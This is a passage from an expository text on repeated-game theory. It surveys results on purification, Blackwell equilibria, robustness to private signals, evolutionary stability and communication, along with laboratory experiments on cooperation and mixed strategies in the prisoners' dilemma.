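In the two-state trigger strategy, players remember only whether they are still cooperating. Their memory is as limited as it could be, but the signals they receive are simple too. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, asks what happens when signals are much richer than memory. Players can then only repeat equilibria of the stage game, whatever their discount factor, if three conditions hold:

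- **Finite past.** In each period, a player sorts past histories into finitely many classes and follows the same continuation strategy after all the histories in a class.
- **Smooth shocks.** Players receive payoff shocks like those in the purification test.
- **Connected monitoring.** Every signal is possible after every combination of actions, and nobody can divide the combinations of their own action and signal into two groups that lead to clearly different beliefs about the others. This requires infinitely many signals.

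For example, suppose a shop's weekly takings can have almost any value, and the owner is more likely to hold her price after a decent week, which she defines as takings of at least 1,000. There must then be some shocks with which she holds after a decent week but cuts after a poor one. If one of these shocks favours holding by 0.01 more than another, she still holds after a decent week with the less favourable shock and cuts after a poor week with the more favourable one. Both choices can be optimal only if a decent week makes holding at least 0.01 more attractive than a poor week does.

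But takings of 1,001 and 999 lead to almost the same beliefs about her rival, so holding must be almost equally attractive after both, and one of her choices is therefore a mistake. The same is true at any cutoff, and having more classes only adds more cutoffs. She must therefore behave the same way whatever her takings, so nothing deters her rival from cutting prices.

Pęski shows that the theorem fails if any one of the conditions is dropped. Without shocks, Ely and Välimäki's strategies can come close to full cooperation. With finitely many signals, some games have equilibria with strict incentives in which, every second period, players respond to the signals from the period before. Without the finite-past condition, these equilibria extend to connected monitoring that is close enough to monitoring with finitely many signals.

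The timing of the shocks also matters. If a player learns the next period's shock together with the latest signal, she can weigh the two against each other before simplifying them into a class. Pęski finds that with this timing and the richest signals, every finite-past equilibrium depends only on the previous period, the kind of memory Bhaskar and colleagues studied in 2008.

An approximate version of the theorem covers finitely many signals if they are finely graded and the number of classes is bounded, but these conditions are very demanding. With two players, two actions each, payoffs of up to 2 and a discount factor of 0.6, it would apply only if no division of the signals separated beliefs by more than about 1/8,000.

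### Where this leaves the trigger strategy

The two-state trigger strategy satisfies the finite-past condition because it needs only two classes of history. The shocks used to test it are also smooth, so the signals determine whether the theorem rules it out.

Two-valued signals are far from connected because they leave a gap between possible beliefs. After a long good record, a player's belief is either 0.980 or 0.485, depending on the latest signal. Conditionally independent signals violate the condition for another reason, which Pęski also notes. A player who has just defected knows that the opponent probably received a bad signal, whatever signal she received herself. The theorem therefore does not apply to Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium, and the earlier calculation of its survival still holds.

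Smoothly varying signals are different. Suppose a shop's takings lie between 0 and 1, with density 2*x* if the rival held its price and 2(1 − *x*) if it cut. An owner who was 90% sure of her rival before seeing her takings should afterwards be sure with probability

0.9*x*/[0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)].

This leaves out the chance that the rival has just received a bad signal too. If the cutoff is still 0.736, she should hold her price when her takings are above about 0.237. But takings of 0.24 give a belief of 0.740 and takings of 0.23 give 0.729, so she cannot treat 0.24 as clearly good and 0.23 as clearly bad. If the two shops' takings are independent, the monitoring is still not connected, because the owner's own price affects what her rival has seen. Pęski's argument still applies to owners who charged the same price. With payoff shocks and finitely many classes, none of them can respond to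 her takings.

She could respond if she weighed her exact takings against her current shock. With shocks of up to 0.05, the belief at which players switched ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. If the same range applies here, the shock determines what she does when her takings are between about 0.206 and 0.271, which happens in 3% of weeks when the rival holds its price. With shocks of up to 0.01, the shock determines her choice in 0.6% of those weeks. Her behaviour approaches a sharp cutoff as the shocks shrink, although it requires infinitely many classes.

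In a game with two periods, such as the fruit trade, this should be enough, because nothing follows the second choice. In an endless game, an owner who only just decides to hold her price is more likely to cut it the next week than one who is confident. Her rival then faces a range of continuation strategies instead of two. Bhaskar and Obara's proof avoids this problem by requiring a clear gap between good and bad signals.

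## Other small changes: discount factors, monitoring and rival strategies

An equilibrium can survive small private preferences and still fail when another detail of the game changes slightly. In the endless prisoners' dilemma with a discount factor of 0.6, players are indifferent at the start if the opponent draws the trigger strategy with probability 0.736. With a discount factor of 0.61, that probability is 0.707. If the opponent kept to 0.736, a player would then strictly prefer the trigger strategy to randomising.

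Players who know the new discount factor can adopt the new odds. But the discount factor may depend on future interest rates or on how long the relationship will last, which players may not know exactly.

### One strategy for every high discount factor

In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore look for strategies that do not depend on the exact discount factor. A Blackwell equilibrium is a combination of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The name comes from a criterion that David Blackwell proposed in 1962 for problems with a single decision-maker. When players see each other's actions, ordinary trigger strategies form a Blackwell equilibrium, because they are optimal at every discount factor above *g*/(1 + *g*).

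Randomising rarely passes. Suppose a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every discount factor in some interval. Let *d*₀ be the difference that the choice makes to today's payoff, *d*₁ the difference it makes tomorrow, and so on. Then

*d*₀ + *d*₁δ + *d*₂δ² + … = 0

throughout the interval. A power series can be zero throughout an interval only if every term is zero, so *d*₀ must be zero. The player must be indifferent on today's payoff alone. In the prisoners' dilemma this never happens, because defecting always pays *g* or *l* more today.

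Belief-free strategies fail for the same reason. At a discount factor of 0.6, the players in Olszewski's example defect after a bad signal with probability 0.868. If that probability stayed the same, a player would always cooperate at 0.61, because she would lose slightly more than she gained by defecting, and always defect at 0.59, because she would lose slightly less.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, under private monitoring, only repeated stage-game equilibrium play remains if signals are conditionally independent and every signal is possible after any actions. The result covers the prisoners' dilemma and similar games, in which today's payoff alone cannot keep players indifferent when they mix. In the first period in which somebody randomises or responds to a private signal, nobody's signals yet help predict what the others will do. That player must therefore be indifferent, which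 the power series rules out. The theorem applies to both belief-free equilibria and Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium.

Slightly correlated signals can avoid the problem. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.03, players could start with the trigger strategy with certainty at any discount factor between about 0.526 and 0.534. Cavounidis and colleagues show that random restarts can make strategies that work over a small range of discount factors work at every high one. Here, a public random draw that let play continue after each round with probability 0.53, and restarted it otherwise, would keep the players' choices on the path of play optimal at every discount factor above about 0.993.

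Some equilibria pass this test but fail under private preferences. In Cavounidis and colleagues' version of the hawk-dove game, two doves earn 4 each, two hawks earn 0, and when a hawk meets a dove the hawk earns 5 and the dove 1. Signals are right 90% of the time. Both players choose dove in odd periods. In even periods, they choose hawk after a hawk signal and choose it with probability 4/9 after a dove signal. Each player then faces a hawk half the time, so both actions earn the same expected payoff in that period and the player is indifferent whatever the discount factor. Playing hawk in an odd period gains 1 but raises the chance of meeting a hawk in the next period to 17/18, which deters a patient player. With payoff shocks, however, players would ignore the signals in even periods, as in the example based on Kandori's idea, and nothing would deter them from playing hawk in odd periods.

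Cavounidis and colleagues leave open which equilibria would pass their test in a game with payoff shocks. In the endless game, shocks alone would not let players keep the same opening strategy when the discount factor changes. With shocks of up to 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.6, a player starts cooperatively when the shock in favour of defecting is below about 0.025. If the discount factor rises to 0.61 and her opponent's probability of starting cooperatively stays the same, she should start cooperatively at any shock below 0.067, and therefore always, since no shock exceeds 0.05. A weaker test that let this probability change with the discount factor would be easier to pass, since a probability of 0.723 restores the equilibrium.

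### From public to private signals

Sugaya and Takahashi start from a perfect public equilibrium and replace the public signal with private ones that nearly always agree. They call the equilibrium robust if, for every such replacement, the new game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour over any given number of initial periods. They require only that disagreements be rare overall, whereas Mailath and Morris required each player to be almost certain, whatever signal she received, that the other had received the same one.

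The difference matters most in borderline cases. Suppose two firms see a market price that is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperated and 0.3 otherwise. They cooperate in the period after a good price and defect in the period after a bad one. With *g* = *l* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is an equilibrium, but a firm wants to cooperate only if it is at least 85% sure that the other will.

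Now suppose each firm observes the price with a tiny error of its own and treats readings above 100 as good. The two readings rarely fall on opposite sides of 100. But a firm whose reading is just above 100 thinks the other's reading is about as likely to be below 100 as above it, so it prefers to defect. If both firms raise the cutoff to allow for this, the same problem arises at the new one, so no cutoff near 100 works, however small the errors are.

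Sugaya and Takahashi prove that in games with two players and two public signals, where either signal can follow any actions, almost every strict public equilibrium fails in this way, except the repetition of stage-game equilibria. The theorem does not cover Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium, in which players start with a private draw and never share a public signal. Small changes in the error rate do little harm to that equilibrium. If 3% of signals are wrong instead of 2%, the opening probability of cooperation rises from 0.736 to 0.772, and later choices remain strict. Signals that vary smoothly are a greater threat, as the example of the shop's takings showed.

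Sugaya and Takahashi prove that belief-free equilibria in two-player games are robust under this test if players are patient enough, signals distinguish actions well enough, and the equilibrium leaves room to adjust its probabilities. The Ely–Välimäki strategy, with cooperation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.244, has such room because neither probability is 0 or 1. A player's best choice does not depend on what she thinks the other has seen, so occasional disagreement between their signals does no harm. If the new signals are wrong slightly more often, the players can restore exact indifference by adjusting their later cooperation probabilities.

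Payoff shocks reverse the ranking, and Sugaya and Takahashi acknowledge that belief-free equilibria may not survive them. Because players in these equilibria are indifferent, mistakes about each other's signals don't change their behaviour, but small differences in taste can. The firms' one-period punishment gives both firms strict incentives, so it withstands payoff shocks of up to about 0.17 as long as the price is public.

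### When other players try a different strategy

In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) considers a large population whose members meet in pairs to play an entire repeated game. Nearly everyone follows the same strategy, but a small group tries another, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every such group earns less than the rest of the population.

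Permanent defectors can invade the belief-free equilibrium in Olszewski's example. At a discount factor of 0.6 and with 2% errors, they earn 0.965 against ordinary players, the same as ordinary players earn against each other. Defectors earn 0 against each other, while ordinary players earn about −0.48 against defectors. Defectors therefore do better on average, however few they are, and they spread until cooperation disappears.

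Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if players repeat equilibria of the stage game. He also proposes a much milder condition, weak stability, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoners' dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation fails even this condition, and so do the versions with review phases.

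The equilibrium with one opening randomisation fails too. Permanent defection is one of the two strategies in the mixture, so it earns the same against the population as the other strategy, 0.596 in the example. Against a permanent defector, another permanent defector earns 0, while the ordinary mixture earns about −0.30. Heller notes that Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria are not weakly stable even though they can survive private payoff shocks.

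### Why play moves away from the opening mixture

The fruit trade shows how an equilibrium can pass one test and fail the other. Of the two plans, each trader does better with the one their partner follows. If no other plans were available, the traders would be playing a coordination game, and their opening mixture is the mixed equilibrium of that game.

When a share *x* of partners is cooperative, the cooperative plan's advantage is 1.7575*x* − 1, which is zero at the original odds of 0.569 and rises with *x*. A small change in *x* in either direction therefore makes the plan that has become more common more attractive, so traders who adjust to what others are doing move further from the mixture.

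Private shocks do not change this. The next table gives traders' best responses when the shock to first-season cheating can take any value between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Expected share of cooperative partners | Advantage of the cooperative plan before the shock | Share of traders who then choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.56 | −0.02 | 34% |
| 0.573 (equilibrium) | 0.01 | 57% |
| 0.58 | 0.02 | 69% |
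| 0.60 | 0.05 | 100% |

If traders expect 58% of partners to cooperate, 69% will do so, and if they then expect 69%, everyone will. Near the equilibrium, a change of one percentage point in the expected share changes the actual share by 1.7575/(2η) points, or about 18 points at η = 0.05 and 88 at η = 0.01. As the shocks shrink, the equilibrium comes closer to the original mixture, but smaller errors in expectations are enough to move traders away from it.

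A rise in the share of cooperative traders does not lead to lasting cooperation either. Once more than about 92% of traders are cooperative, a trader does better by ignoring bad signals, and if many traders do so, cheating becomes advantageous again.

Not all mixed equilibria are unstable in this way. In the single-period game between Row and Column, if Row plays Up more often, Column switches towards Right, which makes Up less attractive to Row. Harsanyi's theorem covers both this game and coordination games. The instability is a serious problem if traders learn by trial and error, but less so if they have worked out the correct odds and expect their partners to use them.

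### Strict incentives through communication

Players who can communicate may not need to randomise. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, study games in which players act, receive private signals and then simultaneously send public messages. Their actions and messages in each period depend on earlier messages, and each message can also report the latest signal.

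In earlier theories, a player's future payoff often did not depend on her own message, so she was as willing to lie as to tell the truth. A slight private preference for one message would then determine what she said. McLean and colleagues instead require that any deviation in action or message that affects play lower the player's payoff by at least η, a fixed amount that is the same after every public history and is measured in units of one period's payoff. Temporary payoff shocks therefore leave behaviour unchanged if they never favour one choice over another by as much as η.

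Patient players can come close to any feasible payoffs above what each can guarantee when the others use pure strategies, under certain conditions. The messages must reveal deviations and distinguish one player's deviations from another's, except where a deviation lowers the player's current payoff by at least η. In the stage game, each player must also lose at least η by changing her action, both when she earns her highest possible payoff and when the others hold her to her lowest. The prisoners' dilemma meets this last requirement if *g* and *l* are at least η, since a player defects in both cases.

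The theorem nevertheless does not cover the two-player prisoners' dilemma. For player 1 to earn her highest payoff, player 2 must cooperate while she defects. The proof requires evidence of player 2's behaviour from messages other than player 1's. With only two players, those messages are player 2's own, and he could defect and still send the messages he would have sent after cooperating. With three or more players, a third player can supply the evidence.

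Strict incentives to tell the truth also require either correlated signals or some randomness in players' actions. If signals are conditionally independent and nobody randomises, a player's signal does not help her predict what the others will report. A message that is strictly best after one signal is then strictly best after every signal, so her messages cannot convey what she has seen. The employer and worker in Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman's model overcame this through random shirking. When signals are suitably correlated, communication can replace the opening mixture.

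The margin η cannot grow with the players' patience. McLean and colleagues show that if every deviation had to reduce the long-run payoff by a fixed share, no equilibrium would meet the requirement once players were patient enough. Their equilibria can therefore withstand a temporary taste for cheating, but not necessarily a permanent one of the same size.

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, identify conditions under which players can achieve nearly efficient payoffs only by communicating. Heller leaves open whether players with conditionally independent signals could sustain evolutionarily stable cooperation without communicating. If they could not, firms with nearly independent sales figures would have to communicate to collude, and competition authorities could focus on preventing that communication.

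## Laboratory evidence on punishment and randomising

People in laboratory experiments manage some cooperation without communicating, even when their signals are private and conditionally independent. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 206 participants at New York University play the same prisoners' dilemma under perfect, public or private monitoring. Each participant played a series of repeated games with changing partners. After every round the game continued with probability 0.9, which served as the discount factor. In the notation used so far, *g* and *l* were both about 0.36, and noisy signals were wrong 10% of the time. Under private monitoring, participants' earnings depended only on their own action and signal, so they could not work out their partner's action from their earnings.

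| Cooperation in the last four games | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| All rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

Cooperation was no lower with private signals than under perfect monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that letting players communicate before a game led to very high initial cooperation, and that under perfect monitoring this was enough to keep cooperation high.

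### Retaliation when signals are less reliable

Hitoshi Matsushima proposed in 1991 that players ignore irrelevant information, and he later helped test how people react to private signals. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) reports the experiment, which recruited 224 students in Tokyo. Half received signals that were right 90% of the time, and the other half received signals that were right 70% of the time. Each student played five repeated games, with a 29 in 30 chance of continuing after every round.

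Two cooperators earned 60 points each, and two defectors earned 15 each. When only one player defected, the defector earned 70 and the cooperator 5. Cooperating therefore always lowered a player's own earnings by 10 points and raised the partner's by 55.

| | Signals right 90% of the time | Signals right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation in the first round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
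| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Difference between good and bad signals | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Difference in a belief-free equilibrium | 0.235 | 0.470 |

In the belief-free equilibrium, the reaction has to double when signals become less reliable. The students' reaction became slightly weaker. If each student counts equally, the two differences are 0.297 and 0.247, and the gap between them is only marginally significant, but the reaction clearly did not double.

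These reactions gave the two groups different incentives. If partners responded only to the latest signal, a student who gave up 10 points by cooperating could expect to get back about 15.5 in the next round with accurate signals, but only 6.1 with noisy ones. With noisy signals, a student who cared only about money would have done best to defect throughout.

Aoyagi and colleagues also found no sign that noise strengthens the reaction. With their payoffs, the belief-free prediction rises from 0.29 under perfect monitoring to 0.37 under public or private monitoring. The observed averages were 0.35 under perfect, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private monitoring. In the second round alone, however, the reaction was weakest under perfect and strongest under private monitoring, although those differences were not statistically significant.

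Barton predicted that noisier monitoring would go with more cheating and a smaller expected loss from it, even if the reaction to each bad signal has to be stronger. The Tokyo results fit the predictions about cheating and expected loss. With noisier monitoring, defections rose from about 15% to 40% of choices, and a defection lowered the partner's probability of cooperating by 12 percentage points instead of 29.

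Barton's mechanism does not fully explain these numbers. It has a player defect when the private gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss. If private gains were spread evenly around the 10 points in the payoff table, most students should have defected when the expected loss was only 6.1. Most cooperated, so they must have had some other reason to. Kayaba and colleagues suggest that people also retaliate for reasons other than money, which may include resentment.

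### Patience or generosity?

Researchers usually have to infer people's strategies from their choices. They draw up a list of candidate strategies and estimate which mixture best explains the data, allowing for occasional mistakes. Aoyagi and colleagues' list included only strategies that involve no randomising. The table shows some of the results.

| Estimated share of participants | Perfect | Public | Private |
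|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Defect forever after one bad signal | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Defect forever after two or three bad signals in a row | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| Keep a tally of good and bad signals | 0% | 11% | 20% |

A player who keeps a tally adds one for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad signal, within limits of 2 and −2, and cooperates unless the tally is negative. Strategies that can overlook a bad signal, in this or some other way, made up 33% of all strategies under perfect monitoring and 51% under private monitoring. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but participants who had always cooperated and seen only good signals were also clearly more forgiving of a first bad signal when monitoring was noisy. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that strategies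 are more lenient and more complex under imperfect monitoring.

The ordinary trigger strategy, on which Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium is based, almost disappeared under private monitoring. This does not count against their theory. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the experiment's payoffs, a late bad signal would still leave a player's belief (0.42) far above the cutoff (about 0.13). The equilibrium would therefore require restarts or interleaved games, as it does for other patient players, and nothing in the experiment prompted participants to use either.

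Kayaba and colleagues included many random strategies among the candidates they considered. They estimated that 53% of students with accurate signals and 59% with noisy ones followed some form of generous tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates with one probability after a good signal and a lower one after a bad signal. Only 13% of all students with accurate signals and 5% with noisy ones reacted about as strongly as the belief-free equilibrium requires. Strategies that wait for several bad signals before punishing accounted for 38% with accurate signals and 21% with noisy ones, so high noise seems to have made these strategies less common in this experiment.

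Some of the disagreement may come from the lists of candidate strategies. A person who retaliates after about half of all bad signals may be randomising or waiting for a second bad signal. If the list contains no random strategies, any remaining irregularity is counted as a mistake. Aoyagi and colleagues' estimates imply that participants under private monitoring departed from their strategies in about 15% of choices. In Kayaba and colleagues' estimates, the rate is only about 2% with accurate signals and 5% with noisy ones.

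### Did signals say anything about the partner?

Under private monitoring in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, a player's last action did help to predict that player's next one:

| Own last action and signal about the partner | Cooperation in the next round |
|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 92% |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 47% |
| Defected, good signal | 35% |
| Defected, bad signal | 11% |

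When a participant cooperates, her partner receives a good signal with probability 0.9. On these averages, he will then cooperate in the next round with probability 0.88 if he cooperated in the current round, and with probability 0.33 if he defected. Her signal about him therefore helps predict what he will do next.

The signal also helps her predict how her partner will respond to her. By cooperating instead of defecting, she raises the next-round cooperation of a cooperating partner by 36 percentage points and that of a defecting partner by 20. Under the belief-free strategy with one period of memory, the two effects would be equal, and she would have no reason to react to her signal. In the laboratory, a good signal made it more likely that her cooperation would have the larger effect.

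The averages do not show which kind of reputation affected behaviour. Participants may have changed their own plans after defecting, as the traders did. But an estimated 27% always defected, and a bad signal also made it more likely that the partner was one of them, which would be reputation in the older sense of beliefs about a player's hidden type.

### Asking people for their odds

Choices alone may never reveal whether people randomise. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite two earlier analyses of the same experimental data. One estimated that 55% of participants played ordinary tit-for-tat, and the other that 90% followed a single type of mixed strategy.

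Romero and Rosokha therefore asked people for their strategies directly. The 124 participants in their main experiment at Purdue University could see each other's actions, and games continued after each round with probability 0.95. After some practice, they set a probability of cooperating, from 0 to 100%, for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A computer then played 20 games for them, using random numbers. They could revise their strategies before a final 20 games.

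In the final games, 83 participants (67%) used a strategy that randomised in at least one situation. Of the 39 who used a pure strategy, 37 chose tit-for-tat, the trigger strategy or permanent defection. About a third of the mixed strategies were close to a pure one. A looser tit-for-tat was common among the rest. In a typical example, the player cooperated 95% of the time after mutual cooperation, 10% after mutual defection, 25% after being the only one to cooperate and 60% after being the only one to defect.

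Participants randomised less as they gained experience. Between the two sets of 20 games, 67 of the 84 people with mixed strategies changed them, compared with 8 of the 38 with pure ones. Among those who changed, 48 made their strategies less random and 24 more random. The less random strategies also tended to earn more. When Romero and Rosokha extrapolated these changes in a simulation, about 90% of strategies ended up at or near tit-for-tat, the trigger strategy or permanent defection.

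The design may have encouraged mixing, because 99 of the 101 slider positions produced a random choice. Participants also could not look back more than one round, so some may have randomised as a substitute for a rule based on more rounds. Romero and Rosokha ran two further versions in which participants first chose between a fixed and a random rule and could look back up to eight rounds. Between 53% and 55% still randomised somewhere, but their choices were on average only about half as random.

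People may also behave differently when they have to plan ahead. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) tested this in a game where players move in sequence, and found no significant difference in cooperation between participants who specified a full strategy and those who chose as they went along. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, however, participants who had just been cheated cooperated 35% of the time when choosing round by round and 12% of the time in the final games. Experience, longer deliberation and the higher stakes of a rule that applies to many rounds could all have contributed to the drop.

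### Where the randomness comes from

None of these researchers designed their experiments to test purification, and the data are compatible with several sources of randomness. Under private monitoring, Aoyagi and colleagues' participants were most predictable when their own action and the signal agreed, and least predictable when the two conflicted. Small private preferences would produce this pattern, because they matter most when the other reasons for cooperating and defecting nearly balance. A population in which nobody randomises would also produce it. After cooperating and receiving a bad signal, a tit-for-tat player defects and a more patient player cooperates, so the average cooperation rate lies between 0 and 1.

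The opening choice raises the same problem. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that when people meet random partners, a mixed strategy can represent a population whose members play different pure strategies. With temporary payoff shocks, someone who defects throughout one game might cooperate at the start of the next, whereas a player whose fixed strategy is to defect would not. The usual estimation method cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes each person keeps to one strategy in all the games analysed.

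Romero and Rosokha's method provides the best evidence of deliberate mixing, because participants chose their odds in advance and a computer carried them out. A passing inclination to defect in one round could not affect the result, so the method also excludes the private shocks on which purification relies. A participant who expected her inclinations to vary might still have entered 70% as a summary of them. Romero and Rosokha suggest other motives, including a taste for randomising and a wish to learn how others respond.

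More recent work varies what players can observe. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study which strategies players choose when public signals are noisy and the correlation between those signals depends on both players' actions, as in Awaya and Krishna's theory.

A more direct test would create the private preferences in the laboratory. In the Tokyo game, for example, an experimenter could add a bonus of between −1 and 1 point to each player's payoff from defecting, redrawn every round and shown only to that player. Players who were exactly indifferent in the original game should then ignore their signals, defecting when the bonus is positive and cooperating when it is negative. Players with a strong enough reason to react to signals, whether resentment or a belief about their partner, should continue to do so. Ordinary mistakes should occur about as often whatever the bonus.
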